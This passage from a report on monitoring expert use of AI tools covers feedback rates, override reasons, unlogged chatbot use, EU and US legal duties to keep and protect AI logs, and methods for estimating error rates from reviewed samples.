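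Rating buttons are optional, and most experts ignore them. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) examines thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of an assistant built into an academic medical centre's record system. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* covers a smaller pilot of the same kind. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses doctors' written comments on Abridge's notes in a large US hospital system. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial deployment in which participants were supposed to give feedback after each analysis.

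| Tool and source | Chances to respond | Share with feedback | Thumbs up, among ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scribe, Dai and colleagues | 50,123 visits | 0.9% | Comments only |
| Hospital assistant, Unell and colleagues | 74,729 interactions | 1.6% | About 61% in the last 19 weeks |
| Record system pilot, *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* | 815 answers | 5.8% | 53% |
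| AI Consult, second version, Korom and colleagues | 155,450 responses | 12.5% | 94.5% |
| AI Consult, first version, Obong’o and colleagues | 75,519 responses | 31% | 99.5% |
| Genomics agent, *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* | 111 conversations | 86.5% | Not a thumbs rating |

The genomics figure suggests that experts will respond if feedback is an agreed step in the work. But it comes from a small group of study participants, and busy staff might not keep responding for years.

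With so few responses, the results depend on who replies and what prompts them to. Resident doctors used the hospital assistant often but rarely rated it, while nurses rated it much more. Of the 470 doctors with access to the scribe, 415 sent no comments and one sent 151, almost a third of the total. One group of complaints about sleep medicine seems to have come mainly from a single specialist, so it doesn't show that the scribe is unusually bad in that field. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses ratings by users of the Claude chatbot, warns that people may be more likely to rate an answer that was notably helpful or notably bad.

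AI Consult had one of the better response rates, but its ratings still place almost no limit on its error rate. Clinicians gave a thumbs down to 1,069 responses and left 135,957 unrated. Even if every rating was correct, the ratings are consistent with any error rate from 0.7%, if all the unrated responses were right, to an implausible 88%, if they were all wrong.

The ratings are not reliably correct either. Experts cannot vote against errors they don't notice, and they may vote against a correct answer because it is too long. For the first version of AI Consult, only 0.5% of ratings were thumbs down. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 visits from three months of the same period. The physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%) and judged 37 of these to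 be major safety concerns. The comparison is loose, because the physicians reviewed only the longest of the tool's four types of answer, while the ratings covered all four. Even so, the thumbs-down rate is not a safe estimate of the tool's error rate.

### The Hyperscribe comments

Written comments take longer to give than a click but are more informative. Clinicians using Hyperscribe sent 107 in about three months, from September to December 2025. Shah and colleagues sorted them by theme and traced many to a specific fault. For example, the tool had attributed a father's psychiatric problems to the patient. After the team rewrote the instructions for telling speakers apart and changed the transcription service, complaints of this kind fell to two.

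The share of comments that reported errors fell from 78.6% in September to 30.0% in December, while the share with praise rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that their repairs worked. The monthly counts may have been small, since as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December could produce these percentages. More importantly, the share of comments reporting errors can fall for several reasons, as this invented example shows.

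| Month | Error reports | Other comments | Share reporting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 26 | 7 | 79% |
| Later: the tool makes fewer errors | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| Later: same errors, but the critics have stopped writing | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| Later: same errors, but users send more praise | 26 | 61 | 30% |

Publishing the counts would distinguish the last row from the others, but not the second from the third, because a tool that has improved can receive the same comments as one whose critics have given up. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may over-represent enthusiastic users.

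Hyperscribe probably did improve. Its median score on a fixed set of 823 test cases rose from 84% to about 95%, with the largest jump when the team switched to newer models. That evidence comes from scoring the same cases repeatedly, and the comments cannot replace such scoring.

Comments are still worth collecting for the faults they reveal. The team cites one patient's data contaminating another's record as an example of a problem that needs longer investigation. An institution should act on a single credible report of such contamination, whatever the response rate.

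### Reasons for overrides

An expert who rejects a recommendation needs perhaps five seconds to select a code for the reason, and much longer to write an explanation. The answer may identify information the AI did not have, such as the kidney result in the hospital letter, but the expert may also have chosen it only because it was the quickest way to close the window.

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* gives some idea of how people use such lists, although its users were explaining ratings, not overrides. They gave no reason for 21 of their 47 ratings. They explained negative ratings more often (16 of 22) than positive ones (10 of 25). Of the 16 reasons for negative ratings, six were "omission" and four were "other", which doesn't help anyone fix the tool. Written comments also came mostly with negative ratings.

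A short list of reasons for overriding the AI's advice, with an optional comment box, probably works best. To test whether the answers are meaningful, the institution can show half its experts the list in reverse order. If both halves favour whichever reason comes first, many of the choices reflect the order of the list. Reviewers can also check a few reasons against the file. If a doctor chooses "patient already tolerates this drug", for example, the file should contain an earlier prescription. Even an honest reason doesn't establish that the override was right, because it is the expert's own account of the decision.

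### First judgements on a random few

When a tool shows its advice as soon as the file opens, the expert's first judgement is the item that takes the most work to collect, because the expert has to stop and commit to a view before seeing the advice.

The institution can ask experts for their first judgement in a small random share of cases, since asking in every case would be unreasonable. If each expert receives 1,500 recommendations a year, a 2% sample is 30 cases, which would take 15 minutes a year at 30 seconds each. An institution with 300 experts would collect 9,000 first judgements for 75 hours of work. If 10% of the recommendations are wrong, each expert's sample will include about three cases with wrong advice, which is far too few to judge an individual, but the whole institution will have about 900.

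In a welfare office, for example, the software might randomly hold back the AI's recommendation in one case out of 50 when a caseworker opens an application. The caseworker would read the file and choose "grant", "refuse" or "cannot tell yet". The software would store the answer and the time, then display the advice. The AI would run in the background while the caseworker reads, so the caseworker would not have to wait for it afterwards.

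The software has to select cases at random before anyone knows what the AI recommends, and record the probability of selection. Experts should not be able to choose which cases they answer questions about, or they will skip the difficult ones. A hospital would need to exempt urgent warnings under a rule it writes in advance, and log every exemption and skipped question.

Asking experts for their own answer first may change their final decisions. An expert who has just answered "refuse" may be more reluctant to change that answer, or may have read the file more carefully than usual. Either would make reliance on the AI look lower than it is in ordinary cases. The institution can check by comparing final decisions in the sampled cases with those in the other 98%. If experts agree with the AI noticeably less often when they have answered first, the question is affecting their decisions, and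 the results come from a slightly different way of working than usual.

### AI use that never reaches the log

All these methods work only if the expert uses a tool the institution knows about. A lawyer who pastes a contract clause into a chatbot on a personal phone leaves no record in the firm's gateway. A doctor may do the same with a list of symptoms. Employers can also miss AI features added by an update to software they already own.

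It is uncertain how much AI use goes unlogged. Noori and colleagues cite a survey in which 48% of clinicians across 109 countries reported using AI in their work. They also report that at least 377 US health systems and providers had piloted or adopted generative AI tools by May 2025. Neither figure separates approved tools from personal ones, so they don't show how much use the logs miss. Both figures cover only medicine, so a law firm or a welfare office would have to find out how much of its own AI use is unlogged.

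Network logs can count visits to well-known chatbots from office computers, but they miss personal phones and usually don't show what the expert asked. A survey reaches further if people answer honestly, which they may not do when the honest answer is that they broke a rule. *Randomised response* is an old technique for this problem. Each expert privately tosses a coin before answering whether they used an unapproved AI tool for work in the past week. Those who get heads say "yes" regardless, and those who get tails tell the truth. Nobody can tell what any particular "yes" means, but the overall rate is easy to recover. If *p* is the true share of users:

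share answering "yes" = 0.5 + 0.5 × *p*

If 195 of 300 experts answer "yes", the share is 65% and *p* is 30%. The coin protects the experts but adds noise, which makes the estimate less precise. The 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, compared with about 5 if the same number of people answered a direct question honestly.

Unlogged use can bias the results as well as leave gaps. If lawyers use the firm's approved tool for routine questions and a personal chatbot for difficult ones, the log will contain mostly easy cases, and the firm will underestimate how often its lawyers receive wrong advice. A caseworker who consults a chatbot before opening the file may enter its answer as their own first judgement. If the approved tool then gives the same answer, the record will wrongly show that the caseworker agreed with the AI independently.

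A ban may make people less willing to admit what they use. The institution would probably do more good by offering experts an approved tool as convenient as the chatbot on their phones and sending its calls through the gateway. It should repeat the survey afterwards, since a rise in logged use could come from experts who previously used no AI.

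## Privacy, consent and the legal duties to keep logs

An institution that routes its experts' AI use through a logging gateway holds copies of medical notes, legal questions and benefit claims, along with a record of how each employee responded to the AI's advice. Some laws require it to keep part of this material for a minimum period, while data protection law limits how much it may keep and for how long. A court can also order it to hand the records over.

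### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on *high-risk* systems. These include tools that help decide who receives public benefits, and AI that forms part of a regulated product, as in many medical devices. A chatbot that a lawyer uses for research usually falls outside this category. The Act calls the company that develops or sells a system the *provider* and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*, so a hospital that buys a tool is normally a deployer.

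| Article | Who has the duty | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Same |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months, monitor the system, inform workers and people affected | Same |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance after release | 2 August 2026 |

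The first three duties were due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as benefit decisions, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to the current two dates a few days beforehand. The earlier date applies to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including benefits, employment and the administration of justice, and the later one to AI in regulated products.

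White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the postponement applies to only one chapter of the Act. Article 72 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since August. It probably has little effect yet, because the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed chapter.

The European Commission's *Article 12* gives three purposes for the logs: spotting risks and substantial changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after release, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, so the provider of a benefits tool has no such list to follow. Logs for remote biometric identification must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

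The six-month minimum can also leave little margin. In the earlier housing case, an office that deleted its logs after exactly six months would have done so less than four weeks after the appeal panel ruled. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* says providers must keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months. Deployers have the same duty. Where reference judgements take a year to arrive, the institution has a good argument for keeping its logs for more than a year.

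Deployers also have to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law. These duties don't require a deployer to estimate an error rate, so a welfare office could follow the instructions and report every incident it noticed without ever auditing a random case.

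Providers have a more active duty. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers* describes a system that collects, documents and analyses performance data throughout the product's life. Some of that data may come from deployers. The European Commission's *Recital 155* explains that the system is meant to let providers learn from experience and correct problems in time. The Commission was going to impose a standard template for the monitoring plan, but the Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. A hospital that signs a contract before then should specify for itself what data it will send the vendor and what analysis it will get back.

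The Omnibus lets the Commission limit several duties for AI in regulated products, including those in Articles 12 and 19, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to decide which. It cannot limit the duties in Article 26, so hospitals would keep their own duties even if device makers were excused from some of theirs.

The other exception covers systems already in use before the new dates. The high-risk rules do not apply to them unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private clinic could therefore use an unchanged tool from 2026 indefinitely without these logging duties. Relying on this exception would be unwise with a language model, because vendors often replace the models and a replacement may well count as a significant change.

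### Limits on keeping the records

The AI Act leaves the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in force. Under the GDPR, an institution may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, and the retention duties in Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act apply unless data protection law provides otherwise. An institution that wants to keep prompts for two years should therefore write down why one year would be too short, for example because a fifth of its appeals take longer. It will usually also need a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people in the records.

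Consent is only one of the legal grounds the GDPR recognises. A public hospital can often rely on its public task and on the rules for managing health services, and a private firm may be able to rely on its legitimate interests. In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in the same package as the AI Omnibus. After the Omnibus took effect, White & Case reported that the GDPR changes were still under negotiation.

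Checking whether a tool makes more errors for one ethnic group requires data that the GDPR protects especially strictly. The Omnibus has made this monitoring somewhat easier by adding Article 4a, which lets deployers use such data to detect and correct bias, though only exceptionally and under strict conditions. They may use it only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. They must also pseudonymise the data, control access to it, share it with no other party and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The article does not require anyone to make these checks.

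### HIPAA and the line between improvement and research

In the United States, the main federal law on medical privacy is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its Privacy Rule lets a hospital use patient data without the patient's authorisation for "health care operations", which include assessing and improving quality. The hospital must limit the data to the minimum necessary. If an outside company hosts the gateway or scores the records, the hospital also needs a *business associate agreement*, a contract that requires the company to protect the data and restricts what it may do with them.

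HIPAA treats research differently from ordinary operations and defines it as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. A hospital generally needs each patient's authorisation for research, unless a review board waives this requirement or the hospital removes enough identifying detail. Quality improvement no longer counts as ordinary operations once its primary purpose is to produce generalisable knowledge.

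A hospital that reviews 500 random records of its prescription checker to decide whether to change the alert threshold is almost certainly doing quality improvement, and publishing the result afterwards doesn't automatically make it research. If the hospital reviews the same records to find out whether language models in general are safe for prescribing, it is probably doing research. Many cases fall in between. Reading existing logs is easier to defend as quality improvement than withholding the AI's advice in random cases to collect experts' first judgements, because withholding advice changes how experts work in order to produce data. A hospital planning to withhold advice in this way should ask its review board first.

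Korom and colleagues call their work at Penda in Kenya a quality improvement study, but they still obtained a national research licence, approval from a research ethics committee, and the agreement of the health ministry, the digital health agency and the county.

HIPAA also requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems containing electronic patient data. This is a security requirement, and a hospital can meet it without storing any AI recommendations. The law's six-year retention rule covers policies and some other compliance documents, so it does not determine how long to keep prompts. If an AI draft becomes part of a patient's chart, state rules on medical records may require the hospital to keep that text much longer.

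### Record-keeping in securities firms

Securities firms have had strict record-keeping duties since long before language models existed. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep communications relating to their business for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. They must store electronic records in a form that nobody can alter or erase, or keep an audit trail from which the original can be recreated. A separate rule generally requires investment advisers to keep records for five years.

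These rules mainly preserve what the firm wrote, sent and received. If an AI tool suggests a bond fund and the adviser recommends it to a client by email, the firm must keep the email. If the adviser rejects the suggestion and sends nothing, it is less clear that the firm has to keep anything. An archive built only for the regulator could therefore hold nearly all the advice that reached clients but almost no overrides, which would make it useless for measuring under-reliance. FINRA, which supervises American brokers, has been moving towards fuller logging. Its 2026 oversight report lists storing prompts and outputs and tracking model versions among the practices firms may want to consider.

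HIPAA and the securities rules cover few law firms or welfare offices. Lawyers have professional duties of confidentiality, and public agencies have their own rules on archives and freedom of information. Anyone setting up monitoring in either place will have to start from those duties and rules.

### Whether clients should be able to refuse

Supporters of monitoring without individual consent argue that checking for errors is part of providing a safe service. Patients cannot opt out of a hospital's infection counts, nor can clients opt out of a bank's audit. Noori and colleagues regard systematic monitoring as a requirement because, as the FDA has emphasised, clinicians cannot feasibly oversee every output of generative AI. Supporters also worry that if people who refuse differ from those who agree, the institution will measure the error rate for a self-selected group.

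The opposing argument is that full records go beyond what people thought they were agreeing to. Someone who tells a social worker about violence at home expects the social worker to write a note. They probably don't expect a company to store the conversation, a model to score it, or a stranger to read it during an audit. An infection count needs only one number from each patient, whereas a full record may contain everything the patient said. People who learn that their conversations are recorded may also tell their doctor or lawyer less, which would harm them directly and make the records less accurate.

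Both arguments are strong, but they partly concern different uses of the data. The case for monitoring without consent is strongest when the institution is checking its own tool, keeps the data in-house and uses them for nothing else. It is much weaker when a vendor wants to train its next model on the conversations, or when researchers want to publish quotations. An institution can reasonably make internal monitoring a condition of using the tool, explain it in plain language, and ask for separate consent to any other use. Where practical, a client who objects strongly should be able to ask the expert to work without the AI.

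If an institution lets people opt out of monitoring, it can still record the time, the model version and the colour of the alert for their cases, without the content of the interaction, where the law permits. These details reveal little about a patient, and they let the institution count the recommendations it cannot audit.

### What the missing 22.3% could hide

Penda's study relied on a general consent form. Patients who signed it agreed to the follow-up calls and to the use of their de-identified data for research. The ethics committee required no separate consent for the study because the data were routinely collected and the study did not change patients' care. Patients could withdraw their data until 15 days after the study ended.

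Of 52,409 eligible visits, 40,745 (77.7%) had this consent. The other 11,664 could differ in ways that matter. A patient who arrives with severe breathing trouble may never complete the form. Others may refuse because they have come about HIV or a pregnancy they want to keep secret, or because they don't understand the language of the form. Consent may also be missing for mundane reasons, such as a busy receptionist forgetting to ask.

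Write *a* for the error rate in visits with consent and *b* for the rate in visits without it. The rate across all eligible visits is then:

overall error rate = 0.777 × *a* + 0.223 × *b*

Suppose reviewers measure *a* as 10%. The overall rate depends on *b*, which nobody has measured:

| Error rate without consent (*b*) | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8.9% |
| 10% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 12.2% |
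| 40% | 16.7% |

For common errors, the visits missing from the audit would have to be very unusual to change the conclusion, but estimates for rare errors are more sensitive to them. If serious errors occur in 3 of every 1,000 visits with consent and 9 of every 1,000 without, the overall rate is 4.3 per 1,000, or 45% higher than the audit's figure. Severity of illness alone could produce such a gap if the sickest patients were both the least likely to sign and the most likely to receive dangerous advice.

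The gap matters less for Penda's main comparison. The clinics assigned the tool to clinicians at random, so missing patients would distort the difference between the two groups only if consent was related to which clinician they saw, or if the tool worked differently for them. Missing patients can still bias an institution's estimate of the error rate itself, because random assignment doesn't correct for who is left out.

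Missing follow-up data add to the losses from missing consent. Penda had follow-up answers for fewer than 40% of the visits with consent. The two groups together had 15,249 visits with outcome data, 29% of those eligible. An institution can check for bias by comparing the visits with and without consent on facts it may lawfully use for its own operations, such as age, clinic, time of day and whether the patient went on to hospital. Similar figures would be reassuring, but the visits could still differ in ways the clinic never recorded.

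### Protecting the records step by step

Earlier, a clinician prescribed cefalexin to patient P-20954 after a warning about warfarin. The same record can show how the main protections work.

The first step is to replace the patient's number with a *pseudonym*, a code that stands for the same person throughout the log. For MedLog, Noori and colleagues instead recommend identifying patients and clinicians by their ordinary record numbers, which makes it easy to link outcomes but also easy to look people up. A program can compute the pseudonym from the number and a secret key. The patient then gets the same code in March and April, so the blood test still links to the alert, but someone without the key cannot work back to the number. If the program used a known formula without a key, a computer could run all ten billion possible ten-digit patient numbers through it and find the match.

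The second step is to store references to sensitive content instead of the content itself, so that anyone who wants to read a note has to pass the health record's access checks. Someone who steals the log alone gets only times, codes and alert colours.

The institution then divides access to the records by role. The AI tool should be able to add records but not read them, which MedLog's write-only channel allows. A reviewer needs the note and the recommendation, but not the patient's or clinician's name. The analyst who calculates error rates needs the verdicts and the model version, and can usually do without the note. A third person holds the key that links records to patients and uses it only when a patient must be contacted. The institution should log who opens the records, because hospitals have a familiar problem with employees looking up neighbours and celebrities.

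*Federated analysis* lets several institutions combine results without pooling their records. Each runs the same calculation on its own data and shares only the totals. Suppose three hospitals find 6 errors in 400 audited recommendations, 3 in 250 and 9 in 350. The combined error rate is 18 in 1,000, or 1.8%. Article 4a forbids passing sensitive data to other parties, but this method might let researchers compare error rates between ethnic groups across hospitals without doing so, if the totals are large enough that nobody can be identified.

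The hospitals can also hide their individual counts from whoever adds them up. They first agree on secret random numbers that sum to zero, say +37, −12 and −25, and each hospital adds one of them to its count. The first hospital reports 43, the second −9 and the third −16. The total is still 18, but whoever adds up the reports cannot work out any hospital's count from its report alone. Federated analysis still depends on every hospital using the same definition of an error, which nobody can check from the totals.

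### Summaries of large groups

The last protection is to release results only for groups of a minimum size, say 20 people. Otherwise, a report that one patient aged over 90 received wrong advice at a small clinic may identify the patient to anyone who works there.

The rule can fail when someone compares two reports. If one shows 6 errors among all 40 patients and another shows 5 errors among the 39 patients aged 90 or under, subtraction reveals that the one patient over 90 had an error. The institution therefore has to check each new report against those it has already released.

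The best-known example for conversations with AI is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described it in *Clio* (2024). A model first extracts features such as the topic or task from each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details. A program converts these short descriptions into lists of numbers and groups the similar ones. A model then writes a title and summary for each group, again without private information. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, and another model checks the remaining summaries for anything that could identify a person. The analyst sees only the groups that are left, arranged from broad subjects to narrow ones.

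Anthropic has since used this method for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude at work. The method's weakness is that several of its safeguards depend on a model following instructions. *Urania* (2025), by Liu, Cohen and colleagues, replaces those safeguards with *differential privacy*, which adds a measured amount of randomness so that including or excluding one person's conversation changes the chance of any result only slightly. This mathematically limits what a summary can reveal, but the summaries lose some detail.

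Neither system would be enough for monitoring expert advice. Clio can show that many doctors ask about drug doses, but someone still has to decide whether the answers were right. The minimum group size also removes the cases a safety team is looking for, such as a dangerous answer that three patients received. It makes sense to use such summaries for reports to vendors, managers and the public, and to have a few authorised reviewers inside the institution read a random sample of the original records.

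### Names hidden in free text

Removing names does not make a clinical note anonymous. One of HIPAA's two de-identification methods requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and small geographic areas, and the hospital must not know that the remaining information could identify the patient. Software can find telephone numbers easily, but it has more trouble with a description like "the dentist whose boat sank during the regatta", which contains no name but could identify the patient to people in a small town.

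Software that removes identifiers also misses some ordinary ones. If 10,000 notes contain 10 identifiers each and the software removes 99% of them, 1,000 identifiers remain. Experts' comments and the AI's answers need the same treatment, because the answers often repeat the patient's details. A language model with a search engine may also be able to identify a patient by connecting clues that a human reader would not bother to follow up.

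Audits cannot avoid free text. In Penda's study, 108 physicians from around the world rated visits from files without patient identifiers. The files still contained the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, clinical note, test results and treatment, because reviewers could hardly judge a diagnosis without them. A neighbour might recognise a patient in Nairobi from these details, although a physician in another country is unlikely to. Institutions should treat free text as identifiable even after removing identifiers, and keep it in a system where reviewers can read it but not download it.

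### The rights of the experts

Records that show whether the AI was right also reveal the expert's mistakes. They may show how fast someone works, when they take breaks and how often they ignore warnings. Penda told each clinician who had the tool how often their visits ended with an unresolved red alert, and how they ranked among their colleagues. By contrast, it asked for written consent before surveying clinicians and kept their answers anonymous.

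Article 26 of the AI Act requires an employer to inform workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk AI system at the workplace, if the workers will be "subject to" that system. It is unclear whether a radiologist who uses an AI tool on patients' scans is subject to the tool. The duty applies more clearly if the employer uses a model judge to evaluate the radiologist, because the Act lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance among its high-risk uses. An institution whose AI tool is not high-risk could therefore create a high-risk system by using a model judge to score its staff.

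The AI Act allows member states to keep or introduce rules that are more favourable to workers, and to encourage or allow collective agreements that do the same. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms this for the amended text. In Germany, the works council has a say in introducing any technical system suited to monitoring employees' behaviour or performance, which would cover most of the logging described here. The GDPR also gives experts a right to see the personal data their employer holds about them and to have errors corrected. Consent is a poor legal basis for monitoring staff, since few employees feel free to refuse their employer.

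American employees have fewer such rights. New York requires private employers that monitor email, internet or telephone use to tell new staff in writing, but no general federal law gives professionals access to the scores a hospital keeps on them.

Whatever the law requires, experts need to know in advance what the institution records, who can see it and whether it can affect their pay or employment. Those who fear punishment can easily avoid being recorded by using a chatbot on their own phone. Reported figures should also cover a minimum number of people, to protect individual experts. Penda's study had 106 clinicians in 15 clinics, or about seven per clinic, so a figure for one clinic's night shift could easily describe a single person.

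### Whether a court can demand the logs

In American civil cases, each side can generally demand material that is relevant, proportionate to the case and not privileged. An AI log is relevant whenever a patient or client claims that bad advice harmed them. Once an institution can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must stop deleting relevant records. Routine deletion under a written schedule is defensible before that point, but deleting the same records a week after a lawyer's letter arrives could lead to penalties.

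European courts usually order less disclosure, but this is changing for defective products. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume the product was defective if the manufacturer does not comply.

A court can order a company to preserve the logs of users who are not parties to the lawsuit, as happened in the copyright case that The New York Times filed against OpenAI in December 2023. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI said that the order did not affect customers of ChatGPT Enterprise or those whose contracts provided for no retention of data. The duty to keep saving new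 logs ended in September 2025.

In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of them had nothing to do with the case and wanted to search for the relevant ones instead. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The court relied on the removal of identifiers and on a protective order that restricts who may see the material. The difficulties of removing identifiers from free text therefore apply here too.

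As the case shows, a court can override a vendor's promise to delete data. Where possible, an institution's contract should therefore bar the vendor from retaining data, and the institution should keep its own log. Client information that experts paste into a consumer chatbot may also end up in a lawsuit between other parties.

Legal privilege generally protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients for the purpose of legal advice, and much of what lawyers prepare for litigation. A law firm's log of AI prompts about a client's case will contain a lot of this material. Sending the log to an outside company for scoring without suitable safeguards could put the protection at risk, so the firm should have its own lawyers review the records or bind the outside reviewers to confidentiality.

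Using a chatbot does not create privilege. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged. The defendant had used the chatbot without direction from his lawyers. A firm's lawyers using an approved tool under a confidentiality agreement have a much stronger claim to privilege, but courts have decided few such cases.

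American hospitals have a further protection under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The Act largely protects material that a hospital assembles to report to a *patient safety organisation*, an outside body that collects and analyses such reports, from use in lawsuits. It does not protect the original medical record, or information that the hospital keeps for other purposes or because another law requires it. Courts will therefore usually still be able to obtain the raw AI log, but the reviewers' analysis of why the tool failed may be protected if the hospital prepares it within its patient safety system. A hospital that wants this protection should store the analysis separately from the log from the start and ask a lawyer to check the arrangement, because analysis copied into the ordinary log could lose its protection.

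## Estimating error rates from a reviewed sample

Expert reviewers cannot read every record, so an institution has to estimate its error rates from a sample. It should define an error, write a scoring form, draw the sample, blind the reviewers, have some records scored twice, and report the result with an interval. The definition should come first, because people who have seen the records may adjust it to suit what they found.

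In the quality study of AI Consult, Korom and colleagues drew 5,666 visits at random and had 108 physicians score them. They report a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups in their table add up to 39,579. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis, so it matters how well the design guarded against bias.

### Defining an error

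An institution can score the AI's advice, the expert's decision, or both. Penda has done each separately. In its 2024 audit, the quality team scored the AI's answers from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). In the later study, physicians scored what clinicians had documented and never saw the AI's alerts, so the study measures the final error rate but does not directly estimate the AI error rate.

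For a tool that gives warnings, wrong advice includes a red alert about a harmless prescription and a green tick on a dangerous one. The definition also has to cover advice that was reasonable given the data the AI had. In the earlier warfarin case, the tool suggested an unsuitable drug because it never received the kidney result. The suggestion was still unsafe for the patient, so it makes sense to count it as an error and record the missing data as the cause.

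The next decision is how serious a fault has to be to count as an error. Korom and colleagues scored four categories (history and examination, investigations, diagnosis, treatment) on a five-point scale, where 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. Their guide for reviewers includes two patients who were given the antibiotic azithromycin. The treatment of a 15-year-old with sinusitis and bronchitis scored 3, and so didn't count as an error, because doctors sometimes use antibiotics for these conditions, although azithromycin is not the first choice. The treatment of a two-year-old with a fever scored 1 because nothing in the notes justified the drug.

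The wording of a scale can exclude a class of mistakes from the error rate. On the investigations scale, a missing test scored 1 or 2, but unjustified tests scored 3, so ordering too many tests never counted as an error. On a separate list of specific faults, reviewers marked unjustified tests in 15.8% of visits with AI Consult and 13.9% without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, but if the tool did encourage unnecessary testing, the main error rate for investigations would not show it.

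### Writing the scoring form

Korom and colleagues described every point on every scale and added worked examples that three physician investigators had agreed on. Reviewers also recorded on the form which specific faults were present and how urgent the case was. Listing the faults takes reviewers longer, but "wrong dose" is more useful to a clinic than a score of 2 for treatment.

A form for monitoring AI advice also needs a "cannot judge" option, so that reviewers don't have to guess when the notes contain too little detail. Its questions should follow a fixed order, so that reviewers read the case and write down what they would have advised before they see the AI's recommendation. Otherwise, a fluent answer may persuade them as easily as it persuaded the expert.

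Some tasks vary too much for one review form to fit every case. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) report in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* that clinicians wrote a separate form for each of Hyperscribe's 823 test cases. The paper also cites an emergency department where reviewers rated notes with a well-known general form and agreed barely more than chance would predict.

Hyperscribe forms typically had five criteria, weighted by importance. Before writing a form, the clinician compared three to five versions of the note and picked the best and the worst. After the form was written, a model used it to score both notes three times, and the team accepted the form only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. Clinicians wrote 5,797 forms, and only a little over half passed. Any institution can test its own form in a similar way, on a few records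 it already knows to be good or bad.

The forms score each note as a percentage of weighted points, which is easy to mistake for an accuracy rate. If a form has 20 points and the correct dose is worth 3, a note with a tenfold overdose and no other fault would score 85%. Hyperscribe's median score of about 95% therefore doesn't mean that 5% of its notes contain an error. To get an error rate, reviewers have to answer a yes-or-no question about each record, such as whether it contains a mistake that could harm the patient.

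### Drawing the sample

A computer should draw the sample from a complete list of recommendations, including green ticks and failed runs. Reviewers should not be able to swap a long or confusing record for an easier one. If they cannot judge a record, it stays in the report as unjudged.

Missing data can shrink a sample after it has been drawn. The field for the patient's main complaint was missing from AI Consult visits after 9 April 2025, so Korom and colleagues had to leave out the history scores from 10 April onwards. They could still use the other three scores for those visits.

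If high-risk records are rare, a simple random sample will contain few of them. An institution can review a larger share of these records, as long as it corrects for the oversampling when it estimates the overall error rate. A hypothetical institution has 20,000 records and classifies 1,000 of them as high-risk, perhaps because the patient was an infant or the drug was dangerous.

| | Low-risk | High-risk | Total |
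|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 19,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Reviewed | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Errors found | 4 (2%) | 30 (15%) | 34 |
| Records that each review represents | 95 | 5 | |
| Estimated errors | 380 | 150 | 530 |

The estimated error rate is 530 in 20,000, or 2.65%. Simply pooling the reviews would give 34 in 400, or 8.5%, more than three times that estimate, because half the reviews came from a group that makes up 5% of the records. The 2.65% estimate corrects for this by using each record's probability of selection.

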